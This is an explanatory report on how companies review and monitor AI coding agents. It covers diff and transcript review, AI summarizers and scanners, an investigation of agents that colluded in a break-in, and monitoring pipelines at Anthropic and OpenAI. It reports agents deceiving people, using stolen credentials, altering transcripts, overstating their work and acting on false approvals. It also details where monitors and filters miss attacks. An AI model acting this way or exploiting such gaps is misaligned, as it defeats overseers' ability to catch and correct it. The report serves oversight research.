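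Sometimes the information a reviewer needs is in neither the diff nor the transcript. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five functions each, in which AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The reviewers did worse when the code was wrong only by the standards of a particular trade. For example, one function calculated part-year insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year, when the rule required the actual number of days. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule will approve this function however much of the session they read, so they need a written specification or a colleague who knows insurance.

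### The case for judging the code itself

Supporters of diff review can reply that a flaw with a lasting effect usually has to appear in the delivered code. If an agent puts a back door into the payment software, the back door will be in the 2,000 changed lines, however innocent the transcript looks. The firm can run those lines, test them for security holes and compare them with the specification without trusting anything the agent said about them.

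A reviewer can also compare the diff with the agent's description to find false claims and omissions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests whose descriptions didn't match their code. In 45% of these mismatches, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes.

Unlike the changed code alone, a session record contains a lot of explanation, which may influence the reviewer. In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the programmers had added notes for the reviewers, who found hardly any defects in that code. Either the programmers had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less careful. The company examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the programmers had corrected their mistakes. There isn't yet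 the same reason to trust an agent's explanations, and Estes and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's reasoning can mislead automated checkers that read it.

Tests can make diff review much stronger. When Guo and colleagues gave their weak reviewers the results of the official tests, two of the six models judged all 122 remaining changes correctly. But someone who knew the right answer had written those tests, which new work rarely has. They then had a model generate tests from the task and kept only those that failed on the old code, so that each one checked something the change was supposed to add. The resulting system caught 76% of the defective changes but also rejected 66% of the good ones, so most developers would soon ignore it.

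AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of planted security flaws in *CyberDual* (2026). These rates are much higher than those in Shenoy's study of sabotaged research, probably in part because a reviewer can prove that a security flaw exists by exploiting it. One model did considerably better on one type of attack when it built or ran the code.

The argument for reviewing diffs alone is therefore strongest when the code is the whole product and the reviewer can test whether it does what it should. It is also stronger when the agent has only an isolated copy of the code, with no internet access or working passwords, because almost everything that outlasts the session will then be in the files it delivers. The more an agent can reach outside those files, the less a diff covers. Diff review is well suited to finding a disabled test, a back door or a faulty calculation, but it cannot reveal that the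 agent read private records, sent data to a stranger, deleted a colleague's jobs or left a shared server in the wrong state.

### Comparing the diff with the full session

The most direct comparison so far used AI reviewers. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had agents produce 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks. A model compared each solution with a correct reference solution and listed 882 problems in total. AI reviewers then examined the solutions with or without the session record, and the researchers counted how many of the listed problems the reviewers found.

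Reviewers with only the diff and the surrounding code found 23.0% of the problems on average. Access to the full session raised the average to 25.9%, but it helped in only four of the six combinations of coding model and review software. Reviewers with this access opened only about 10% of the session text.

Two ways of preparing the session helped more. One kept only the messages between the user and the agent. In the other, the reviewer turned the session into a list of questions, each tied to evidence in the record and a place in the code, and then checked each question.

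| Material given to Luo and colleagues' AI reviewers | Share of all problems found | Share of problems behind failed tests found | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Messages only, with the diff | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| List of questions from the session, with the diff | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

A session can help a reviewer decide what to test. In one case, an agent adding a feature to a Python library that converts data from one form to another wrote that the feature would respect any custom conversion rules a developer had set. The reviewer checked this claim by setting a custom rule and running the code, and found that the new feature ignored the rule.

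The comparison probably overstates the value of the session for finding such faults. Diff-only reviewers did not receive a separate description of the task, while the session contained the user's original request. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing what the user wanted, which a company can tell its reviewers without giving them a transcript. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. In every combination, diff-only reviewers found some problems that those with the list of questions missed.

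The comparison understates the session's value in one way, because it counted only problems in the finished code. A reviewer who noticed that an agent had leaked a customer's address would have received no credit. The faults were also ordinary mistakes, not sabotage, and no human reviewers took part.

Estes and colleagues plan an experiment in which some people would see only the diff, others the raw session, and others a short set of facts extracted from the session, each with a reference to the step it came from. The experiment would mainly measure how often people approve incorrect changes. To settle what companies should review, it would also need to include sessions in which the agent did something harmful but delivered good code. Everyone should receive the original request and the same amount of time, and the researchers should also count false alarms.

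The time limit is essential because reading a session takes time away from reading the code. A reviewer with four hours for the payment change can read all 2,000 lines at 500 an hour. If they spend two of those hours on the transcript, they have to read the code at 1,000 lines an hour. AgileConnection doubts that reviewers going at that speed are looking at the code at all. The diff-only group would miss nearly all the harm that left no trace in the files, but it might find more of the flaws in the code. If one group found 50% of those flaws and the other 65%, researchers would need about 170 independent reviews of flawed code in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

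Researchers could run part of this comparison on sabotaged code. In April 2026, Gan and colleagues published a benchmark that tests whether models, and people helped by models, can detect and repair sabotage in machine-learning codebases. Giving some of these auditors session records as well would show how much the records help them do this.

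## Whether AI summaries and transcript searches can be trusted

A reviewer who spends four hours on the payment code has no time left to read the transcript of the session that produced it. The practical alternative is to read an AI model's summary of the transcript. This takes minutes, but the summary may leave out the one passage that mattered, and a reviewer who hasn't read the transcript can't tell.

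### How a model condenses a transcript

If a transcript is too long for a model to read at once, software splits it into parts, and models summarise each part and then merge the summaries. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this method to study how agents changed during training, and gives the approximate size of the text at each stage.

| Stage | Text going in | Text coming out |
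|---|---|---|
| Summarise one run | 50,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Merge the 36 summaries in a batch | 360,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Look for patterns across all 50 batches | 500,000 tokens | A set of hypotheses |

The 1,800 runs contained about 90 million tokens, so the last model read one token for every 180 in the original. That is reasonable for finding a trend, because a habit that appears in hundreds of runs will probably remain in the summaries. A single act in a single run is much easier to lose. If the payment transcript goes through two rounds of summary, and the model has an 80% chance of keeping the disabled test in each round, the chance that the reviewer reads about the test is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

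Splitting the transcript into parts can also hide harm that builds up slowly. An agent might copy customer records into a file labelled as test data at midnight, compress the file at two and upload it at four. If these steps fall into different parts, each looks routine, and a model that sees one part at a time is unlikely to mention any of them. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe this as the usual difficulty with long runs, where signs of risk are sparse, delayed and spread out. Their system first compresses the whole run into an internal representation, then gives this to a second model along with the original record. It was up to 12.6 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives. The compressed version helps the second model judge the run, but people can't read it because it isn't ordinary text.

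### Searching with a question

A reviewer can also start from a question, such as whether the agent disabled any tests, and have a model look for the answer. Transluce, an AI research organisation, built the tool Docent for this kind of work. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript could already run to hundreds of thousands of tokens when Docent came out in 2025.

Docent runs the same question on each transcript in a separate model call, then uses one more call to sort all the answers into groups. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of asking whether agents tried to open files that didn't exist, then grouping the failures by cause. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent with GPT-5 on 1,634 transcripts to compare agents' success rates when GPT-5 had flagged a given behaviour and when it had not.

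A model searching for disabled tests should be less likely to miss one than a model writing a general summary. However, such a search finds only what someone thought to ask about, so it would not reveal that the agent had pasted a customer's address into a public website.

Both methods are much safer if each claim links to the original passage. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs, numbers the messages in a transcript so that a model can link its answer to particular ones, as Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the model cite its evidence, because models sometimes claim to have found things that clearly aren't in the transcript. A reviewer can check a claim by following its link, but an event the model left out has no link, so links protect against invented findings much better than against omissions.

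Citations also become less direct with each added layer of analysis. In Docent, a step can cite only what it received directly, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. If the last step received only answers from an earlier step, its citations lead to those answers, and the reviewer must then trace them back to the transcript.

Transect, the AISI software for long runs, puts labelled phases on a timeline and links each label to its source. In the 13-million-token research run, it labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the labelling may have missed some because each output could have only one main label. They had the same model label every output five times, and all five labels for the type of research activity agreed in 81.7% of cases. This shows that the labels are fairly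 repeatable, but not that they are correct, because the model could repeat the same mistake.

Transect also labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. These labels are enough to show how the main agent divided the work, but a reviewer looking for misconduct needs to know what the sub-agents did.

### Building a scanner and checking it

UK AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND and other evaluators set out a common seven-step procedure in a guide by Dubois and colleagues. CAISI contributed lessons from its search for models that had cheated on its tests. The guide calls any automated method for finding patterns in logs a scanner. Evaluators first decide what they want to know, organise the logs and read some by hand. They then turn their general question into specific signs to look for, build a scanner, validate it and use the results.

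Choices made while preparing the logs affect the findings. In the guide's worked example, the researchers removed empty and incomplete runs before they began. That makes sense when comparing test scores, but it could be a serious mistake when investigating misconduct, because a run that broke off suddenly may be the one in which something went wrong.

The researchers in this example wanted to know why models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. They read some transcripts and found agents refusing to carry out important steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others worded differently. The researchers then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a model sort whole transcripts into them. At first the model sometimes carried on with the challenge instead of grading the transcript,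 so they rewrote its instructions.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 cases by hand, and the scanner chose the same category in 99.0% of them. But when the researchers reviewed the results, they found agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, and they had to widen their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. Agreement with human labels shows that a scanner applies a definition correctly, but the definition can still be too narrow. Unlike sabotage, refusals are also fairly easy to recognise and were common in this example.

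Some of the guide's other advice matters more when the target is rare. If a scanner reports only what it finds, people should also read a sample of what it passed over to estimate how much it missed. People labeling the cases should ideally not see the scanner's answers first. Changing the model means validating the whole scanner again. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a study that followed the guide, tried three models as the reader and found that the choice mattered.

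Dubois and colleagues say it is an open question how reliability falls as transcripts get longer. Models are known to overlook things in the middle of long texts, so a model that scores well on short transcripts may not do as well on a session of several million tokens.

### The METR and Redwood review

Three outside reviewers had to rely on AI analysis to understand the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine records of the incident, and they published their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a shared message board, where they looked for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers had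 to establish what the agents did and why, how they worked together, and whether they tried to conceal it.

The reviewers had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' full chains of thought. They also received 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files, and after the reviewers reassembled them, the board contained over 70,000 messages and files. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, reading them all would take one person about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work.

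They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the agents' reading limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

The reviewers ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked further into some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The reviewers read the write-ups and the passages the analysis agents had picked out. They also read many of the messages and some randomly chosen transcript excerpts.

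The reviewers couldn't keep up with even the analysis agents' write-ups, which ran to well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, a thousand pages take about 33 hours to read once, without checking anything. For three of the twelve searches, the reviewers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had thought of alerting a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. A search for anything interesting produced many claims that did not hold up, but it also found real conflicts between agents.

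More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers later had another analysis agent look at the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan and the agent that submitted the code might have thought the repository's owner had too.

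Here the second summary was even more lenient than the first, so asking for another summary may not help a company catch a misleading one. Wijk and colleagues worry that the anecdotes and summaries they received made the agents look less deceptive than they were, and perhaps also more impressive and better coordinated. The bias is probably hard to avoid, since much of a transcript consists of the agent explaining why its next step makes sense.

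The reviewers also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had misled them on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran the same model as the analysis agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had cooperated in conduct they knew was not allowed. The reviewers noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any.

The researchers tried to check the agents' analysis by hand, but a message or line of reasoning often made no sense without much of the surrounding text, so checking one claim could mean reading a long stretch of transcript. In practice, they had to trust the agents to a substantial extent. They thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Giving the agents better instructions helped somewhat.

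Even so, the reviewers judged that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. This seems right, because the alternative was to leave nearly all of the transcripts unread, and the analysis agents led the reviewers to many passages they would never have found.

How far to trust such analysis depends on whether it claims that something happened or that it didn't. If an analysis agent reports that an agent posted stolen credentials, a person can check by opening the transcript, but nobody can check in this way that something never happened. A company that uses AI summaries to clear sessions is relying on this second kind of claim, which is the hardest to check. For example, the searches found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people, but this finding rests almost entirely on the model's reading, and the reviewers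 acknowledge that they may have missed much clearer examples.

### Whether the record was complete

A summary also can't cover transcripts that the reviewers never received. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those. OpenAI found six of the 15 in a more thorough search, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the original set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

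For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected all of the period's transcripts that contained the message board's address. The reviewers drew another 100 messages, and this time, for 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. It linked six more to an agent in the set but could not identify the author of the last one.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from this that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because 99 matches out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 94.5%. The transcripts held only a bit over 90% of the activity because many had gaps or ended early.

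After the first visit, the reviewers said they could not draw confident conclusions. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read particular messages, which let them reconstruct several large joint projects. An early search for deception had missed that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts.

This test worked because the message board was a separate record of the same events. Many companies could run a similar test with their own system logs. The payment firm could pick 100 database queries from the server's log and look for each one in the agent's transcript. If ten were missing, the firm would know that a summary of the transcript left out part of the session, however accurate it was otherwise.

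The investigation still had limits. The agents had also communicated in other places, though probably much less. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, held the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The reviewers said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, except where they noted it.

### The agent's own account

The agent's closing message is the summary that nearly every user reads, and it is the least independent one because the agent is describing its own work. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists a 2025 investigation in which Transluce used Docent to study how OpenAI's o3 model reported actions it had made up.

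Newer evidence shows that unreliable reports are common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. These claims were not necessarily lies, since an agent can sincerely overstate what it has achieved, but the effect is much the same for a reader deciding whether to check the work.

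Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent, asked to repair a database that was missing its tables, added code and told the user the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment.

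When agents' final reports are wrong, they mostly overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports were not supported by the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a final version of its code that it had never run. Another 21 reports admitted failure or partial completion, and the record contradicted none of them. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate could be as high as 13%, but a reviewer has more reason to believe an agent that reports failure than one that reports success.

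Some agents check their work more carefully than these results might suggest. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and two of them ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 of their steps. The study also confirmed 13 exaggerated claims, including two in which an agent said it had finished although its work passed none of the hidden tests. Running the tests is a good sign, but the reviewer still needs to see the results.

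An AI model can catch many false reports if it can compare them with the transcript. Yang and colleagues built a detector that lists the checkable claims in a report and looks for evidence of each in the transcript. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers just asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The detector's instructions drew on errors the researchers had catalogued, so a company would probably do better to give its models a list of common exaggerations than to ask them whether a report is honest.

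Agents also write summaries for themselves to work from after context compaction. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how often such summaries by two small open models contained permissions or restrictions that the record didn't support. AI readers confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%.

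These mistakes can lead an agent to act without permission. In one of Chu's examples, a person approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the agent's summary still presented the change as approved. The agent made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false statement with neutral text, the agent did not make the change in any run. Over a larger set of cases with false permissions, the same edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 in 120 runs to 7.

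A reviewer who opens such a session halfway through, or a model that summarises only the later part, will see an agent acting on an approval that seems genuine. Either would have to read the messages from before the summary to find that the person had changed their mind. Chu also cites OpenAI, which found summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI's checks flagged 2.15% of the summaries from one model in training and 0.27% from another, and the company reports that better grading lowered the rate in later runs.

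### What would show that a summary is safe to rely on

A company could test its summaries by planting known events in real transcripts and counting how many the summaries mention. The events should include both obvious misconduct, such as a leaked password, and harm that a reader can see only by connecting several distant steps. They should also be spread throughout the transcripts, because models may overlook the middle. If the summaries mention all 59 planted events, the company can be 95% confident that they omit fewer than 5% of events of that kind. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 events with no omissions.

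When a model summarizes a transcript in several rounds, first in parts and then by merging them, the company should record the round in which each missing event was lost. If most are lost in the merging, a longer final summary may solve the problem. If they are already missing from the first round, the company needs a better model to read the transcript, or larger parts.

To check separately for false claims, people can follow the pointers for a random sample of statements and decide whether the passage supports each one. Wijk and colleagues did a similar check on one technical part of their work. Their transcripts didn't show when individual actions took place, so they estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. To test these estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five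 minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. They had no correct answers to compare with their findings about the agents' motives, so they could not give an error rate for those findings.

An AI summarizer's tendency to adopt the agent's viewpoint needs its own test. A company could take a transcript in which an agent breaks a rule and make two versions, one with the agent's excuse and one without. The actions would be identical, so a reliable summarizer should describe them the same way. If it describes the rule-breaking as a reasonable workaround only when the excuse is included, reviewers should not use its summaries to judge conduct.

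The most important test would compare which sessions two groups of reviewers choose to escalate. One group would get the summary with its pointers, and the other would get the full transcript and enough time to read it. At the reading speed used earlier, a 200,000-token transcript takes about ten hours to read, so the second group would need 500 hours for 50 sessions. Reading longer sessions in full is impractical, so for those the company would have to depend on planted events.

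If the summaries passed these tests, the company would be justified in relying on them only for the kinds of misconduct it had planted, in sessions of similar length, and only until it changed the model. Passing also wouldn't show that a summary would reveal sabotage as subtle as that in Shenoy's study.

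## How much reaches a human through automated monitors

An AI summary helps only with a session that someone has chosen to look at. At companies that run agents on a large scale, an automated monitor usually selects those sessions, and nobody reads most of the rest. The value of review then depends on how many bad sessions reach a person who acts on them. Companies publish only some of the figures needed to calculate that.

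### How a monitor scores a session

A monitor is usually a language model with written instructions about what to look for. It receives all or part of a session and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests that Anthropic described in 2025, an agent receives an ordinary main task and a harmful side task. The monitor receives the transcript but no description of the side task, and returns a suspicion score out of 100. A score of 80 or more counts as catching the agent. If the score is lower and the agent has completed both tasks, the sabotage counts as a success.

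In the payment example, a monitor might give the disabled test a score of 60, because agents often skip tests for harmless reasons. With a threshold of 80, the session would not be flagged. Lowering the threshold to 50 would flag it, along with many sessions in which nothing was wrong.

The score also depends on what the instructions list as suspicious. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the list for Anthropic's monitors as of August 2026. It covers severe violations of what the user wanted, deceiving the user, weakening security, sabotaging the task, making agents harder to observe, and anything that contributes to one of eight routes to catastrophe. thezvi would add any activity the monitor can't explain. Without that addition, the list covers only problems Anthropic has already thought of, though including it would probably cause more false alarms.

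A monitor that reads only actions can see that an agent deleted 300 files. If it also reads the prompt, it can check whether the user asked for that, and the chain of thought may show why the agent did it. In some experiments, though, monitors with less information often did better than monitors that read all of an agent's reasoning and tool calls. Having the monitor extract the relevant passages before judging them can help. With one small model, this raised detection of sabotaged code by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, but the benefit varied between settings.

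A monitor may score each exchange separately, which makes long sessions more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and a session contains 500 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the true figure would be lower, but a low false positive rate per exchange can still put a large share of long sessions on the list for human review.

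### How reading time limits the threshold

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 sessions a week, of which 20 are bad, and its reviewers can read 50. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

| Threshold score | Sessions flagged | Bad sessions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,000 | 18 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 95 | 50 | 6 |

The reviewers can read every flagged session only if the threshold is 95, where the monitor's recall is just 30%. The company could instead keep the threshold at 80 and use another model to pick 50 of the 1,000 flagged sessions. If this filter keeps 70% of the bad ones, about 11 reach the reviewers instead of six. The company can also use a slower and more thorough model as the filter, since it has to read only 1,000 sessions.

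However, the filter also discards five bad sessions that the monitor had correctly flagged. The monitor's recall of 80% does not reflect this loss.

### The chance of getting through every stage

A bad session leads to action only if the company monitors it, the monitor flags it, the filters keep it and a reviewer escalates it. The chance of all four is:

share of sessions monitored × monitor recall × share surviving later filters × share the reviewer escalates

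In an invented example, a company monitors 90% of 1,000 bad sessions (900), the monitor flags 80% of those (720), reviewers receive 70% of the flagged sessions (504), and they escalate 60% of the ones they receive (about 302). The overall rate is about 30%. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 38%, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 50%.

This multiplication is exact only if each rate describes the sessions that reached that stage. Companies are more likely to have an average rate for each stage, perhaps from different tests. These averages can mislead because sessions that are hard to catch at one stage tend to be hard to catch at the others. Suppose half of the bad sessions are blatant and half are subtle, and the company monitors 90% of each.

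| Bad sessions | Monitor recall | Survive filters | Reviewer escalates | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 95% | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| Subtle | 65% | 45% | 30% | 8% |
| Simple average of the rates | 80% | 70% | 60% | 41% |

The average rates are the same as before, but the company now catches 41% of bad sessions instead of 30%. Nine in ten of those it catches are blatant. The low figures for subtle cases are plausible, given how much Shenoy's auditors missed.

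The stages can also depend on each other, which can make the overall rate lower than the product of the stages' individual rates. An agent may be most likely to misbehave in the kind of work that the company monitors least, or the filter may regularly drop a type of misconduct that the monitor is good at flagging. Both seem to have happened at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic has published

rud.is sets out how much internal activity each of Anthropic's two monitors covered, according to the company's August 2026 report.

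| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Agent's output | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Agent's output | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have a real impact, from common coding agents | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
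| All other traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

At a 25% sampling rate, a session with ten such tool calls has a 94% chance of having at least one in the sample, and the accompanying prompt usually contains much of the earlier session. At 0.2%, even a session with 100 opportunities to be sampled has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring, so these rates are probably out of date.

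A company can also be wrong about how much its monitors cover. rud.is describes a different Anthropic safeguard, a set of classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The classifiers were off for all traffic from Anthropic's human feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges, between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that switched them off also stopped the system from logging their flags, so the most obvious sign of a fault was missing. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

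Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) contains the most detailed published recall figures. The table shows some of the results for the monitor that also reads prompts.

| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, by an agent using extended reasoning | 97% |
| Attacks that people wrote for an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
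| Real internal sessions with reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| A set of hard test cases | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 63% |
| The best attack strategy found by METR's tester | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The fall from 87% to 63% is a bad sign for long sessions. But on Anthropic's own test set, recall was 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text added, so the effect of length seems to vary a lot by case. Both lengths are still far shorter than the 13-million-token sessions described earlier.

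These results are for a version of the monitor that reasons before giving a verdict, whereas an earlier version answered immediately. The change raised recall on one set of attacks from 70% to 93%, but the share of ordinary traffic flagged also rose from 0.3% to 1%, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more traffic overall. Of the seven real sessions, the newer version flagged one fewer than the earlier version.

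Anthropic's other monitor, which reads only the agent's output, did worst on short pieces of synthetic reasoning about high-stakes actions, flagging 72% of them. It sometimes missed cases where the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it, even when Anthropic thought the signal was clear enough to catch.

Anthropic's filter removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. To check whether it also removed attacks, Anthropic mixed the five attacks from its internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and four of them reached the top of the review queue. With only five attacks, the true share that would reach the top could be from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the filter regularly without measuring how the changes affect recall.

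In real sessions, Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the filter focuses on catastrophic risks. A company may reasonably decide that deleted jobs matter less than a stolen model, but a user whose jobs were deleted would consider this a monitoring failure.

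The pipeline also found several of the most dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took in internal use, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. It detected a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave in rare circumstances, which the company's pre-deployment assessment had missed. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest, the monitoring found agents getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates include only detected misconduct, so if the pipeline catches 30% of cases, the true rates are more than three times as high.

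### Red-teaming and repeated attacks

Companies have also let outsiders test their monitoring. METR (2026) reports that its staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system, with substantial access to internal information. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model.

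Anthropic adds that none was as severe as the weaknesses it already knew about. thezvi points out that this is not very comforting, because it means the company had not yet removed the worst weaknesses it knew of. Anthropic answers that its models don't mention these weaknesses when asked to guess where the monitoring is weakest, so it treats them as lowering the monitoring's recall by a fixed amount, not as a gap that a model would seek out. That is reasonable for a model that doesn't know about them, but it becomes less safe as models get better at working out how a company monitors them.

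Anthropic's case also depends on a model attacking more than once, which would give the monitor several chances. To support this, Anthropic supposes that a model gets *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is greatest when that probability is 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1). As *n* grows, this approaches 37%, leaving a 63% chance that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

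However, the 63% consists of about 37% in which the model never attacks and 26% in which it attacks at least twice. If the model attacks at all, the chance that it attacks again is 26 out of 63, or about 42%. The chance is lower for a model that attacks more rarely. Anthropic may be right that real attacks would usually be repeated, but this calculation doesn't show that, and a pipeline that catches 30% of bad sessions would often have only one chance to catch the model.

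### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI reports much higher coverage. It says it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that most of the rest comes from custom or local set-ups. When OpenAI described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most capable models. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including tool calls and the chain of thought, and the more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

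In its first five months, OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of coding sessions, according to IT Brief UK. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for misconduct such as coherent scheming. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 conversations that triggered moderate alerts, many of which came from the company's own deliberate tests. That is about 46 conversations a week, close to the 50 or so that Anthropic's researchers read.

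The behaviour OpenAI found included attempts to upload files to the public internet and to plant instructions for users. It found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. How reassuring this is depends on the system's overall detection rate, which OpenAI hasn't given. If the rate were 30% and the chances independent, the system would still have about a 6% chance of missing all of eight serious cases. If the rate were 8%, as in the invented example of subtle misconduct, it would have about the same chance of missing all of roughly 34 cases.

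Outside researchers have also tested OpenAI's monitoring by attacking it. METR announced in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on this and found several new vulnerabilities. This does not mean that OpenAI's monitoring is worse than that of companies whose systems no outsider has tested.

### GovAI's critique

GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring from what the companies publish. It objects that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the later filters pass those attacks on to a person. It also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison with employee reports, because employees may notice only obvious cases.

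GovAI recommends that companies make five changes:

- Report the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
- Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
- Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers then escalate.
- Report the time between an attack and its detection.
- Make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

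The first three figures multiply to give the overall chance of catching an attack. In the invented example, they would be 0.9, 0.56 and 0.6, since GovAI's second figure combines the monitor's recall with the effect of the filters. Combining them is a good choice because it prevents a company from getting credit for flags that its own software discards.

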